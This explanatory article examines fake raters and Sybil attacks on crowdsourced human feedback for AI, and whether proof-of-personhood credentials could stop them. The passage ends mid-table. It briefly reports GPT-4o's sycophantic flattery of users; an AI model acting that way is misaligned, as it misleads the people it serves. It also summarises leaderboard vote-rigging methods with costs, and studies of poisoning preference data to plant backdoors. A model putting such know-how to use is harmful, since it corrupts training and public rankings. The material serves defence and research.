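# Proof of personhood and fake raters in crowdsourced human feedback for AI

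## Open rating pools and why they attract fake raters

Developers of AI chatbots train and rank their models partly on the judgements of large numbers of people, called raters, who may be paid or unpaid. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, or presses a thumbs-up button under an answer, and the developer adds that choice to a collection of many thousands. An open rating pool is a source of ratings that strangers can join with little or no vetting. Each account in such a pool counts as a separate rater, so one person can pose as fifty raters by opening fifty accounts, and a program can open even more.

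Proof of personhood means any method that lets someone show they are a human who has not already registered. One such method, World ID, enrols people by photographing their irises. Another uses cryptography to let people show that they hold a valid passport without revealing their name. Whether these methods would make ratings more trustworthy depends on how ratings are used in training, who supplies them and what a cheat stands to gain.

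### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices to change a model's behaviour. It starts with a language model that can already continue text and that the developer has tuned on examples of good answers. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax form, and has it produce two answers. A rater reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the choice form one record of preference data. With enough records, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to score any answer with a single number, which is higher for the kind of answer that raters picked.

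From then on, the reward model scores responses in place of the raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The language model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Because no person needs to read the new responses, a few thousand choices by raters can shape the scores of millions of answers. A bad batch of choices therefore matters more than its size suggests.

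Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training relies on raters because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, but people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. A rating records only which of two answers the rater preferred, and both may be wrong.

To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

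P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. Training works in the opposite direction. The developer starts with the raters' choices, and the algorithm adjusts the scores until those choices are as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is again about 1.

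The formula has no term for who made the choice. If one person with 46 accounts adds 46 votes for B, the count becomes 73 to 73, and the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B falls to zero. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the choices. The most common way to do this, direct preference optimisation, uses the same curve to link choices to scores, so the 46 votes would count there too.

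### Four kinds of pool

In paid crowd work, a labelling company recruits people over the internet and pays them by the hour or by the task. Some platforms take nearly anyone who signs up, while others ask for a degree or an interview. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs the buyer about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. Data arrives in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early ones for poor quality. Ratings also become less useful over time, because they work best when they concern answers from the current family of models. Labelling companies therefore have to put many people to work at short notice, which probably leaves little time to check who they are.

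Volunteer projects pay nothing. The non-profit LAION organised one such project, OpenAssistant, in 2023 to build a free counterpart to ChatGPT. People could join through a website, write prompts and replies, and rank other people's replies. In return, they got to take part in a public project and perhaps gained some standing among its contributors.

A public arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models side by side and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Anyone with a browser can take part and gets free use of the models in return. The votes are used to rank the models publicly, so developers care about an arena even when they never train on its data.

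Developers also collect ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots, which any user can press. The user's only reward is the hope of better answers later. A thumbs-up applies to one answer rather than a pair, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not fit it directly, but developers have other training objectives that accept single labels.

OpenAI has confirmed that these button presses can reach training. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believed that this and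 other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs data as a routine part of how the company teaches its models.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also influenced the decision to launch. Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users and looked at their ratings and side-by-side preferences, among other measures. The results were good, and the company launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

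Nobody has suggested that fake accounts played a part in this. The users were genuine, and many of them liked agreeable answers. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and because several changes shipped together, it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. But the episode shows that ratings from a button anyone can press can influence the behaviour of a widely used model.

### How much frontier developers depend on open pools

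Most of the human judgement used to train the leading models in 2026 appears to come from contractors rather than the public. Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. It adds that chats may be used in training when users send feedback through the thumbs and feedback buttons. Anthropic can therefore draw on both workers and users, but the summary does not give the proportions.

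Automated rewards have replaced some human rating. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, and the result serves as the reward. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model assesses each criterion, and the system combines the results into one score. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, chatbots trained on people's ratings were good at sounding clever but not reliable enough, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in their field looks like.

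People still rate AI output, though. The feature follows a writer who worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. On her first project she wrote prompts, ideal answers and the criteria behind them, and on her second she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Mercor told the site that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an AI avatar interviews applicants to such platforms by video, and Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of its applicants.

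Outsiders cannot calculate what percentage of frontier training data comes from each kind of pool. Lambert notes that even the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the latest systems. The companies' own statements suggest that open pools are a secondary input to frontier training. OpenAI, for example, used thumbs data as an additional signal beside a primary one. Open pools probably matter most for tone and personality, where no program can check the answer, and for public rankings. Contractor pools supply much more training data, and the vetting that separates them from open pools has failed more than once.

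### One attacker, many identities

Computer scientists faced the problem of false participants long before chatbots, and Douceur named it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper concerns peer-to-peer networks, in which a computer might store copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it. This protection works only if the machines are separate. Douceur therefore distinguished an entity, which exists in the world, from an identity, the name under which it appears to others. A remote computer can observe only identities. Douceur defined a Sybil attack as one entity forging multiple identities. In a rating pool, this means operating many accounts that pass for different participants in order to gain undue influence.

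Douceur proved that without a logically centralised authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large system can meet. A system with no authority can test newcomers by requiring work that uses resources, such as solving a computational puzzle. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If a network has to admit someone with one old laptop, someone with a hundred such laptops can join as a hundred people. The timing of the test matters even more, because unless the system tests everyone at the same moment, an attacker can pass once, free the resources and pass again under a new name, as often as desired.

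Letting members vouch for newcomers does not help much. If q members can admit a newcomer by vouching, then q colluding members can admit any number of fake identities, and so can a single attacker with enough resources to obtain q identities. To keep fake identities out without an authority, all participants would need to have nearly identical resources and test all identities at the same time, and each newcomer would need more members to vouch for them than there are bad participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at scale.

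*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that the certifier must somehow ensure that each entity gets exactly one identity. Douceur offered no method for doing so. Proof-of-personhood schemes attempt to provide such a method for human beings.

### What a fake rater gains

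The most common motive is probably pay. Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, ran a programme called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI systems, and was meant to staff it with specialists in the relevant fields. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an *Inc.* magazine investigation of the programme between March 2023 and April 2024, based on internal documents and former contractors. Contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam: gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated by GPT models. Many lacked the advanced degrees the tasks required. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that nobody ran background checks or verified qualifications, and recalled once receiving 800 spammers at the same time from another team. Many spammers got paid, and some whom the company caught came back using a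 VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from.

The countermeasures included memos instructing staff to refuse or remove contributors from entire countries, among them Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and advice to supervisors to run submissions through an AI-text detector. Scale AI disputed the story, saying that it contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything went to customers. The internal documents are strong evidence that the spam existed, but no outsider has shown how much of it reached Google's models.

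Stricter vetting has not put an end to false identities. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that former Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials, from as early as November 2024, to get past the company's identity checks. The Croatian edition, Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, reports that a former employee watching candidates' video interviews expected home offices but saw a room with several people in identical headsets. Another candidate's interview showed the same room from a different angle. Mercor has since set up an anti-fraud team and hired Persona, an identity-checking company. One source said that the suspected operatives worked up to 80 hours a week and delivered excellent code. Checks on the quality of work would not have caught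 them, since someone other than the person on the contract can do good work.

Promotion is a second motive. A developer gets free publicity when its model climbs a public ranking, so its staff or hired helpers have a reason to vote for the model, provided they can recognise its answers. A shopkeeper has a similar reason to press thumbs-up whenever a chatbot recommends the shop.

The remaining motive is to influence what a model tells other users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that feedback from a single ordinary user could make a language model adopt false claims or write insecure code. They tested small open models in a simulated training pipeline, not a commercial product, so the finding shows only that such an attack is possible.

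These motives affect the data differently. Someone who rates only for pay doesn't care which answer wins and may click at random. If a fifth of the raters in the earlier example do so, A's share of the votes drops from 73 per cent to about 68 and the gap in scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.77, but A still comes out ahead. A hurried rater who always picks the longer answer is more harmful, because those votes would train the reward model to score longer answers higher. A promoter or a saboteur pushes every vote the same way and can reverse the ranking.

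### Why ordinary sign-up checks do not count people

Most websites already ask newcomers for something. In light of Douceur's results, each request either relies on an authority that was not set up to count people or tests for a resource that an attacker can reuse.

Email addresses are free, and providers let the same person open many. A phone number is a somewhat better check because a telephone company issues it, but the company keeps track of subscriptions rather than people. One person can hold several numbers or rent one for the few minutes it takes to receive a code. A family may also share a single phone, in which case the check turns away real people. Douceur warned about relying on outside authorities in this way. Some networks in his day told machines apart by their internet addresses, which made them dependent on whoever allocates addresses, and a change in the allocation rules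 could unintentionally undo their security. VPNs, which the Scale AI spammers used, defeat the same sort of check.

Payment details seem to be even stronger evidence of identity, because banks have to identify their customers, but a payout account shows where the money goes, not who did the rating. One person can also have accounts at several banks. According to Forbes, a Mercor manager enrolled his father and brother as experts and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. A bank would have found nothing wrong with either name. Arenas and volunteer projects don't pay raters, so they have no payout accounts to check.

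A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. At best, it shows that a human was present for a few seconds. The same person can solve another one a minute later under a different name, a weakness Douceur found in tests that are not taken simultaneously. Some people also solve CAPTCHAs for a fee, and software has become good at solving them.

These checks still help because each raises the price of forgery, the money it costs to obtain one more identity that passes the check. A pool that requires a phone number costs more to flood than one that requires nothing. But the checks don't guarantee that each person has only one account.

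### Five conditions for counting accounts as people

A developer who fits the Bradley-Terry model multiplies together the probabilities of all the recorded choices, which treats a thousand records from a thousand accounts as a thousand separate observations of what people prefer. This is justified only if the accounts in the pool meet five conditions: humanness, uniqueness, control, independence and own judgement. A proof of personhood, by definition, addresses the first two at enrolment, while the other three concern what happens afterwards.

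- Humanness: the account belongs to a human. A program that registers an email address and votes by itself fails here.
- Uniqueness: the account belongs to a different human from every other account in the pool. A worker's second account, opened to collect a second wage for the same task, fails.
- Control: the human who enrolled still operates the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work, and an account fails once its buyer starts rating with it.
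- Independence: the account's ratings do not follow a common instruction or a common payer. An employee with a single, genuine account in an arena fails if she votes for her company's model because her manager asked all the staff to.
- Own judgement: the ratings express what that human thinks of the answers. A contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better and submits its choice fails, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several people who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools.

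## How much influence fake accounts can buy

The clearest evidence of how much extra votes can change a ranking comes from Arena, because the site's operators publish some of their voting records and anyone can use them to recalculate the ranking. In 2025, two research teams added rigged votes to a copy of about 1.7 million votes from the site, then called Chatbot Arena, and observed how the ranking changed. Neither team cast rigged votes on the live site.

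### Promoting a single model

Arena hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted, so anyone who wants to promote a model must first recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this easy. They collected answers from 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words each answer contained. With well-chosen prompts, it distinguished most target models' answers from those of other models more than 95 per cent of the time. Even the length of an answer gave some indication of which model wrote it.

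They then simulated an attacker who votes for the target model whenever a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate identifies it, and otherwise abstains. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 rigged votes. To cast them, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts. Most prompts led to no vote because the ranking covered 129 models and each battle involved only two of them. With even sampling, a given model appears about once in 65 battles.

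Other moves in the same simulation took fewer votes:

| Change in the simulated ranking | Rigged votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o mini, fourth to first | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, first to fifth | 1,315 | 82,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

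Llama 13B took few fake votes to move, partly because it had only 2,443 honest votes, against 47,703 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Arena scales its Bradley-Terry ratings so that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a model has won half of 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents and an attacker adds 100 wins, its record becomes 600 wins to 500 losses and it gains about 32 points. If the model had fought 50,000 such battles, the same 100 wins would add less than one point. A newly listed model is therefore an easier target than an established one. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a model join the ranking with as few as 1,000 votes, though most collect more.

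Huang and colleagues warned Chatbot Arena's developers in August 2024, and the developers worked with them on the study and supplied the simulation software. When the paper appeared in January 2025, the developers said they were not aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because in Huang and colleagues' tests, an attacker who consulted the public ranking and otherwise voted as most people do could easily avoid detection.

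### Voting in battles between other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears skips more than 98% of battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* how votes in those battles can also raise the target's ranking.

Their method works because the Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together. A vote against a rival ranked just above the target lowers the rival's score, even if the target isn't in that battle. If a third model wins a battle, its score rises, and the target's earlier wins over that model now count as wins over a stronger opponent, which raises the target's score too. An attacker who can recognise all the models can therefore choose the more helpful vote in nearly every battle.

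The two studies count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters, so their figure should be compared with Huang and colleagues' 206,000 interactions, not the 3,127 votes.

Min and colleagues say that hundreds of rigged votes are enough to improve a model's ranking, but their detailed results by number of votes start at 5,000. That many votes lifted six models from an average of 92nd place to 87th, but gained them one place at most when cast only in the target model's own battles. With 50,000 votes, the gains were about 22 places, or 13 when voting only in the target's battles. Models near the top barely moved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, GPT-4o mini stayed fourth, and GPT-4o stayed third or rose to second, depending on the variant of the method. A few hundred votes may lift a model past a close neighbour, but these results do not show that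 hundreds could take a model from fifth place to first.

These figures also assume that the attacker knows which models are competing. When the attacker could identify the models in only half of the simulated battles, the gain from 20,000 votes fell from about ten places to between four and six. But a classifier trained on 25 models could tell which one had written an answer about 79 per cent of the time on new prompts. On the real site, it correctly identified at least 22 of 30 answers from each of three models.

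*InterPol* (2026) tests a strategy between the two on about 140,000 newer votes. The attacker promotes the target when it appears and otherwise votes against any of the three top-ranked models. The attacker needs to recognise only four models and does not have to keep up with every new release.

### Smaller rankings are easier to move

Arena now runs separate rankings for tasks such as coding and search, and some of them have far fewer votes than the main one. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of about that size, with 55 models and just over 100,000 votes. Adding up to 10,000 rigged votes could lift a model by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten. Many models could move up two or three places with fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move, since a small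 gain in score carried them past several rivals.

*Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues that found a smaller effect. Making 10 per cent of the votes hostile or careless shifted a model by up to five places. The studies used different data and voting strategies, so a given percentage of bad votes does not always shift a model by the same number of places.

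Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If this holds for the main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, 2,000 rigged votes on the small ranking correspond to about 100,000 on the main one.

Honest votes can distort a ranking too. In one of Fleisig and colleagues' attacks, the voter picks the better answer every time but asks only the kind of question the target model handles well. Prompting in Hungarian lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th. As few as 500 such prompts could change a ranking. Another attack adds copies of other models to the ranking and needs no false raters. Proof of personhood would not stop this attack, and would hinder the first only by limiting how many prompts one person could contribute.

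A ranking can also be fragile without any attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would most change the order. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two votes out of 57,477 was enough to change which model came first, which shows how small the lead at the top can be. Two fake votes would not necessarily have done the same, because the researchers could search the whole dataset for the two most influential votes, while an attacker has to add votes in whatever battles the site offers.

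### Defences and incidents since 2025

Chatbot Arena already had some defences when Huang and colleagues began their work. It used Cloudflare's bot protection, limited how fast people could vote, looked for suspicious voters and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. By January 2025 its developers were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service.

It is hard to tell from outside which of these defences are in use in late 2026. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* is marked as out of date, and its replacement contains nothing about logins, voting limits or bot checks. A site may have good reason to keep such details from attackers. Fleisig and colleagues say that rankings already use bot detection but that verified logins might be necessary, which suggests that verified logins are not yet standard.

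The best-documented case of gaming since then involved a developer, not fake accounts. In 2025 Meta submitted to LMArena a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to appeal to human voters. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version came second in the ranking, and that users found the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Meta had labelled the submitted model experimental, but many people assumed it was the public release. LMArena then tightened its rules. Checking the voters would not have prevented this, because their preferences were genuine.

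An anonymous forum user claimed to have manipulated the ranking with automated votes and made thousands of dollars by betting on the outcome. The site's operators replied that a simple script would not get past their protections and that an attacker might not notice the site filtering out the votes. The public exchange did not settle whether the votes had counted.

### What an attack costs

Huang and colleagues offer a formula for the price of an attack:

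Total cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

Here N is the number of actions the attacker must take and m is the cap on actions per account, so the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up. Each account costs c_account, each action costs c_action, and building the classifier that recognises the models has a fixed cost of c_detector, which Huang and colleagues estimated at no more than $440. Without a cap or other defences, one account could cast every vote and each action would cost almost nothing, so the $440 would be nearly the whole cost. That figure describes an unprotected site, and Chatbot Arena has always had some defences.

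Now take the 206,000 interactions that lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first and suppose that each account may make 100. The attacker needs 2,060 accounts. At $1 each, for accounts that need little more than an email address, they cost $2,060. At $30 each, an illustrative price for an account with a verified identity, they cost $61,800. The cap matters as much as the price:

| Cap per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $30 each |
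|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 206 | $206 | $6,180 |
| 100 | 2,060 | $2,060 | $61,800 |
| 10 | 20,600 | $20,600 | $618,000 |

A stricter identity check makes an attack more expensive but does not rule it out. Whether $61,800 would deter someone depends on what first place is worth to them. It would probably deter a hobbyist, but a company about to launch a model might see it as a modest marketing expense, though the company would also risk being caught.

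The cap and the identity check depend on each other, because an attacker could get around a cap of 100 interactions per account by opening more free accounts, or pass an expensive identity check once and then vote without limit. Proof of personhood could make a cap more effective by preventing the same person from returning under another name. The cap also has to last, because if it resets every day, an attacker with 206 accounts can make 206,000 interactions in ten days. At $30 an account, that would cost $6,180, a tenth of the earlier figure.

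The cap has to be a compromise, because some genuine visitors vote a lot. Huang and colleagues suggest basing it on how many votes ordinary users cast, for example the median. Their records contained about 1.67 million votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. A lifetime cap of ten would therefore leave many people unaffected, but it would cut off the enthusiasts who contribute much of the data. Logins could also change who takes part and how they vote, since some people behave differently when they are not anonymous.

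The second term in the formula can exceed the first. If the site required a CAPTCHA for each interaction and a solving service charged a fifth of a cent, the attack would cost only another $412. Huang and colleagues also proposed rejecting or giving less weight to prompts that someone had already used. An attacker would then have to spend about $2.20 on a new prompt and classifier for each interaction, or $453,200 for 206,000 interactions, far more than the verified accounts cost in the example. However, this defence would be weaker against a classifier that works on unfamiliar prompts, such as the one Min and colleagues built.

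By this formula, the same identity check protects a small ranking much less than a large one, because an attacker needs to buy fewer accounts. Suppose an attacker needs 2,000 votes to move a model up two or three places and can use nearly every battle. With a cap of 100 votes per account, that takes 20 accounts, which cost $600 at $30 each. On a ranking with 5 million votes, the attacker would need a corresponding 100,000 votes, which would take 1,000 accounts and cost $30,000.

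Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced attacker could hire many people to vote from legitimate accounts, and that this would be almost impossible to prevent. They also tested ways to detect suspicious voting patterns, but these too only make an attack harder.

### Poisoning preference data

An attacker who poisons training data may want to influence how a model behaves for years, not just raise its ranking. Poisoning means adding false records or changing the labels on existing ones. Many experiments have studied backdoors, which change a model's behavior only when a secret word or phrase appears in the prompt.

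Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their attacker was a rater who could write prompts as well as label answers, and who wanted the model to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger word appeared. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful answers when the trigger was present from 75 to 44 per cent. But the attacker had to poison about 5 per cent of the data for the backdoor to carry over to the chatbot trained with that reward model.

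Direct preference optimisation, which has no reward model, may be easier to attack. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) implanted a backdoor in open models of about 7 billion parameters by poisoning as little as 0.5 per cent of the data. Their attacker could examine the dataset and choose the records with the greatest influence on training. A rater in an open pool normally sees only the comparisons the platform provides, so the result applies more to an insider than to an ordinary fake account.

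A shopkeeper or a political campaign might instead want a language model to mention a chosen person, company or other entity in a favourable or unfavourable light. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues tried this on Flan-T5 models by adding preference records of their own design to existing datasets. The attack was effective when the added records equalled 1 to 5 per cent of the original data, and it did not need a trigger word.

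*PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2024) tested a wider range of models, 21 in all, by altering a small part of the preference data used to train them. The attacks aimed either to insert chosen content into answers or to make answers worse when a trigger appeared. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The strength of the attack had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data, and there was no threshold below which poisoning was clearly harmless.

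These results come from older open models, and developers have since changed both their models and their training methods. Later work has not settled on a single figure. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many invented comparisons an attacker must add to an existing dataset to make the trained model follow a specific policy, meaning a complete rule for how to respond. It finds that the attacker may need to add a large number. Forcing a whole policy is harder than planting one backdoor, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier experiments.

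A result from another stage of training points the other way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on ordinary text. An attacker could add documents to that text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same number may not apply to preference data, where the records and the training method are different. But if something similar holds there, a larger dataset would offer less protection than the percentages suggest.

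### From poisoned records to accounts

Poisoning studies usually report the percentage of data poisoned, while an identity check limits the number of accounts. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons and lets each account contribute 50. Poisoning 1 per cent of the data, or 1,000 comparisons, would take 20 accounts. The 0.5 per cent in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment would take 10 accounts, and Rando and Tramèr's 5 per cent would take 100. If verified identities cost $30 each, 10 accounts would cost $300, 20 would cost $600 and 100 would cost $3,000. In a paid pool, the attacker would also earn wages, which might cover the whole cost.

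These are small sums, but an attacker needs more than accounts. In several of these experiments, the attacker could also write prompts or choose which records to change. Volunteers in projects such as OpenAssistant could write prompts, and so can chatbot users who rate answers with a thumbs-up button. A contractor who only compares answers to assigned prompts has much less control and may never see a prompt that contains the trigger. The number of accounts needed also depends on how the developer uses the feedback. A single user was enough in the simulated pipeline that Hillel and colleagues built.

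Developers can make an attack more expensive without stricter identity checks by having several raters judge each comparison. If three randomly chosen raters judge each one and the majority decides, an attacker with 1 per cent of the accounts controls only about 0.03 per cent of the results. To control 1 per cent, the attacker would need about 5.9 per cent of the accounts. With 50 judgements per account, 100,000 comparisons would require 6,000 accounts, and the attacker would need roughly 350 of them instead of 20. The developer would have to pay for three times as many judgements. The calculation holds only if the attacker cannot choose which comparisons the accounts receive.

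## What a proof of personhood proves

The $30 accounts in the cost examples came with a verified identity. But a website can verify several things about a person, and most of these checks would not stop a rater from opening a second account.

### Four separate claims

People often confuse four claims: "a human is present", "this human has not registered before", "this is the same human as last time" and "this human is named X". Each can be true without the others.

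A webcam check that asks a visitor to turn their head shows that a human is present. Like a CAPTCHA, though, it does not stop the same person from passing again under a different name.

Unlocking a phone with a fingerprint shows that the person holding it is the same one as last time. It doesn't establish the person's name or rule out a second account on a second phone. Ford (2020) explains in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that this check is much easier than detecting duplicates, because the phone compares one finger with one stored print, while to detect duplicates an issuer must compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled.

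A person's true name doesn't show whether they have registered before. Maria Lopez can register, marry, and register again under her married name, truthfully both times. A name also doesn't show who is at the keyboard. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) note in *Personhood credentials* that fraudsters can buy photographs of people holding up their passports.

Finally, someone can enrol for the first time at a public event, wearing a mask and giving no name, and then hand the account to a program. This person had not registered before, but no human is present when the program votes. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024) describes a similar case on Idena, a blockchain project that tested its members with puzzles. "Puppeteers" paid real people to keep proving their uniqueness and held the secret keys to those people's accounts.

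A proof of personhood supports the second claim. The issuer establishes at enrolment that the applicant is a human it has not enrolled before, and the holder can later show this without giving a name. The proof does not establish that the same human is still using the account. Porcelli (2026) states this limit in *Clear Human Web*, a proposal for websites that admit only visitors with a person behind them. The proof there shows that someone with an identity document vouches for the browser, but that person need not be the one reading the page.

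### What a personhood credential requires

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential as a digital credential by which an issuer, such as a state, company or non-profit, certifies that it believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from it. They expect such credentials to withstand advances in AI because software cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Enrolment should therefore depend on a physical event, such as a visit to a passport office.

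Adler and colleagues set two requirements for limiting the number of credentials. An issuer must give each person at most one, which means checking every applicant against those it has already enrolled. The credential must also expire, or the holder must periodically show that they are still the person who enrolled, for example by presenting the same passport again. Otherwise a thief or buyer could use it indefinitely. Because rechecking people without learning more about them is hard, they suggest that some issuers may find short expiry dates easier.

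The other two requirements protect privacy. Under minimal disclosure, the issuer keeps as little identifying information as it can. A website learns only that the visitor holds a valid credential or, if the visitor agrees, that they have not yet used it there. With unlinkable pseudonyms, the holder appears under a different code on each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can connect the codes, even if they pool their records.

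The privacy requirements can depend largely on mathematics, but the limit of one credential per person depends on clerks, scanners and registers. Adler and colleagues therefore write that the issuer "aims" to issue only one to each person.

### A rating platform's gate, step by step

Suppose an arena wants to give each person one account. With a personhood credential, it could admit a rater called Ana as follows.

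1. Ana applies to an issuer, which checks that she is a human it has not enrolled before.
2. Her phone generates a long random number, the secret, and never sends it to anyone.
3. The phone puts the secret through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The result is a commitment. The issuer adds this one commitment for Ana to a public list. It can note that her passport number has been used without noting which commitment is hers.
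4. When Ana joins the arena, her phone computes a nullifier from the secret and the arena's purpose, which might be the text "rater account at this arena". The same secret and purpose always give the same nullifier.
5. The phone sends the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a secret that gives one of the commitments on the list, and the same secret gives this nullifier for this purpose." The proof reveals neither the secret nor which commitment it belongs to.
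6. The arena checks the proof against the public list and looks for the nullifier in its own records. If the nullifier is new, the arena stores it and opens an account. If it is already there, the arena turns Ana away.

Adler and colleagues sketch the same design with public keys in place of commitments. The statement in step 5 needs both halves. The first stops people from registering with a made-up secret. Without the second, Ana could prove fifty times that she was on the list, and each proof would seem to come from a different person.

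If the phone had to process every entry in a list of a million commitments, the proof would be slow. Many systems therefore combine the commitments in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single code remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The phone then has to prove only that about 20 steps lead from its commitment to the final code.

The arena has to choose its purpose text with care, because if the text includes the month, every rater gets a new nullifier each month and can register again, with a new allowance under any cap on votes per account. Renewing a credential can have the same effect. If Ana's credential expires and her phone generates a new secret when she renews it, her nullifier changes too. The arena should then close accounts when their credentials expire, or she will have two accounts.

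### Three raters and two platforms

A small example with real arithmetic shows how the gate catches a second registration. Ana, Ben and Chloe have the secrets 5, 11 and 19. Each commitment is 2 raised to the power of the secret, and only the remainder after division by 47 counts. An arena uses 7 instead of 2 to calculate its nullifiers, and a chatbot company that collects thumbs-up ratings uses 9:

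commitment = 2^s mod 47, arena nullifier = 7^s mod 47, chatbot nullifier = 9^s mod 47

Here s is the secret and "mod 47" means the remainder after dividing by 47. For Ana, 7^5 is 16,807, which is 357 × 47 plus 28, so her arena nullifier is 28.

| Rater | Secret (on the phone) | Commitment (public list) | Nullifier at the arena | Nullifier at the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 32 | 28 | 17 |
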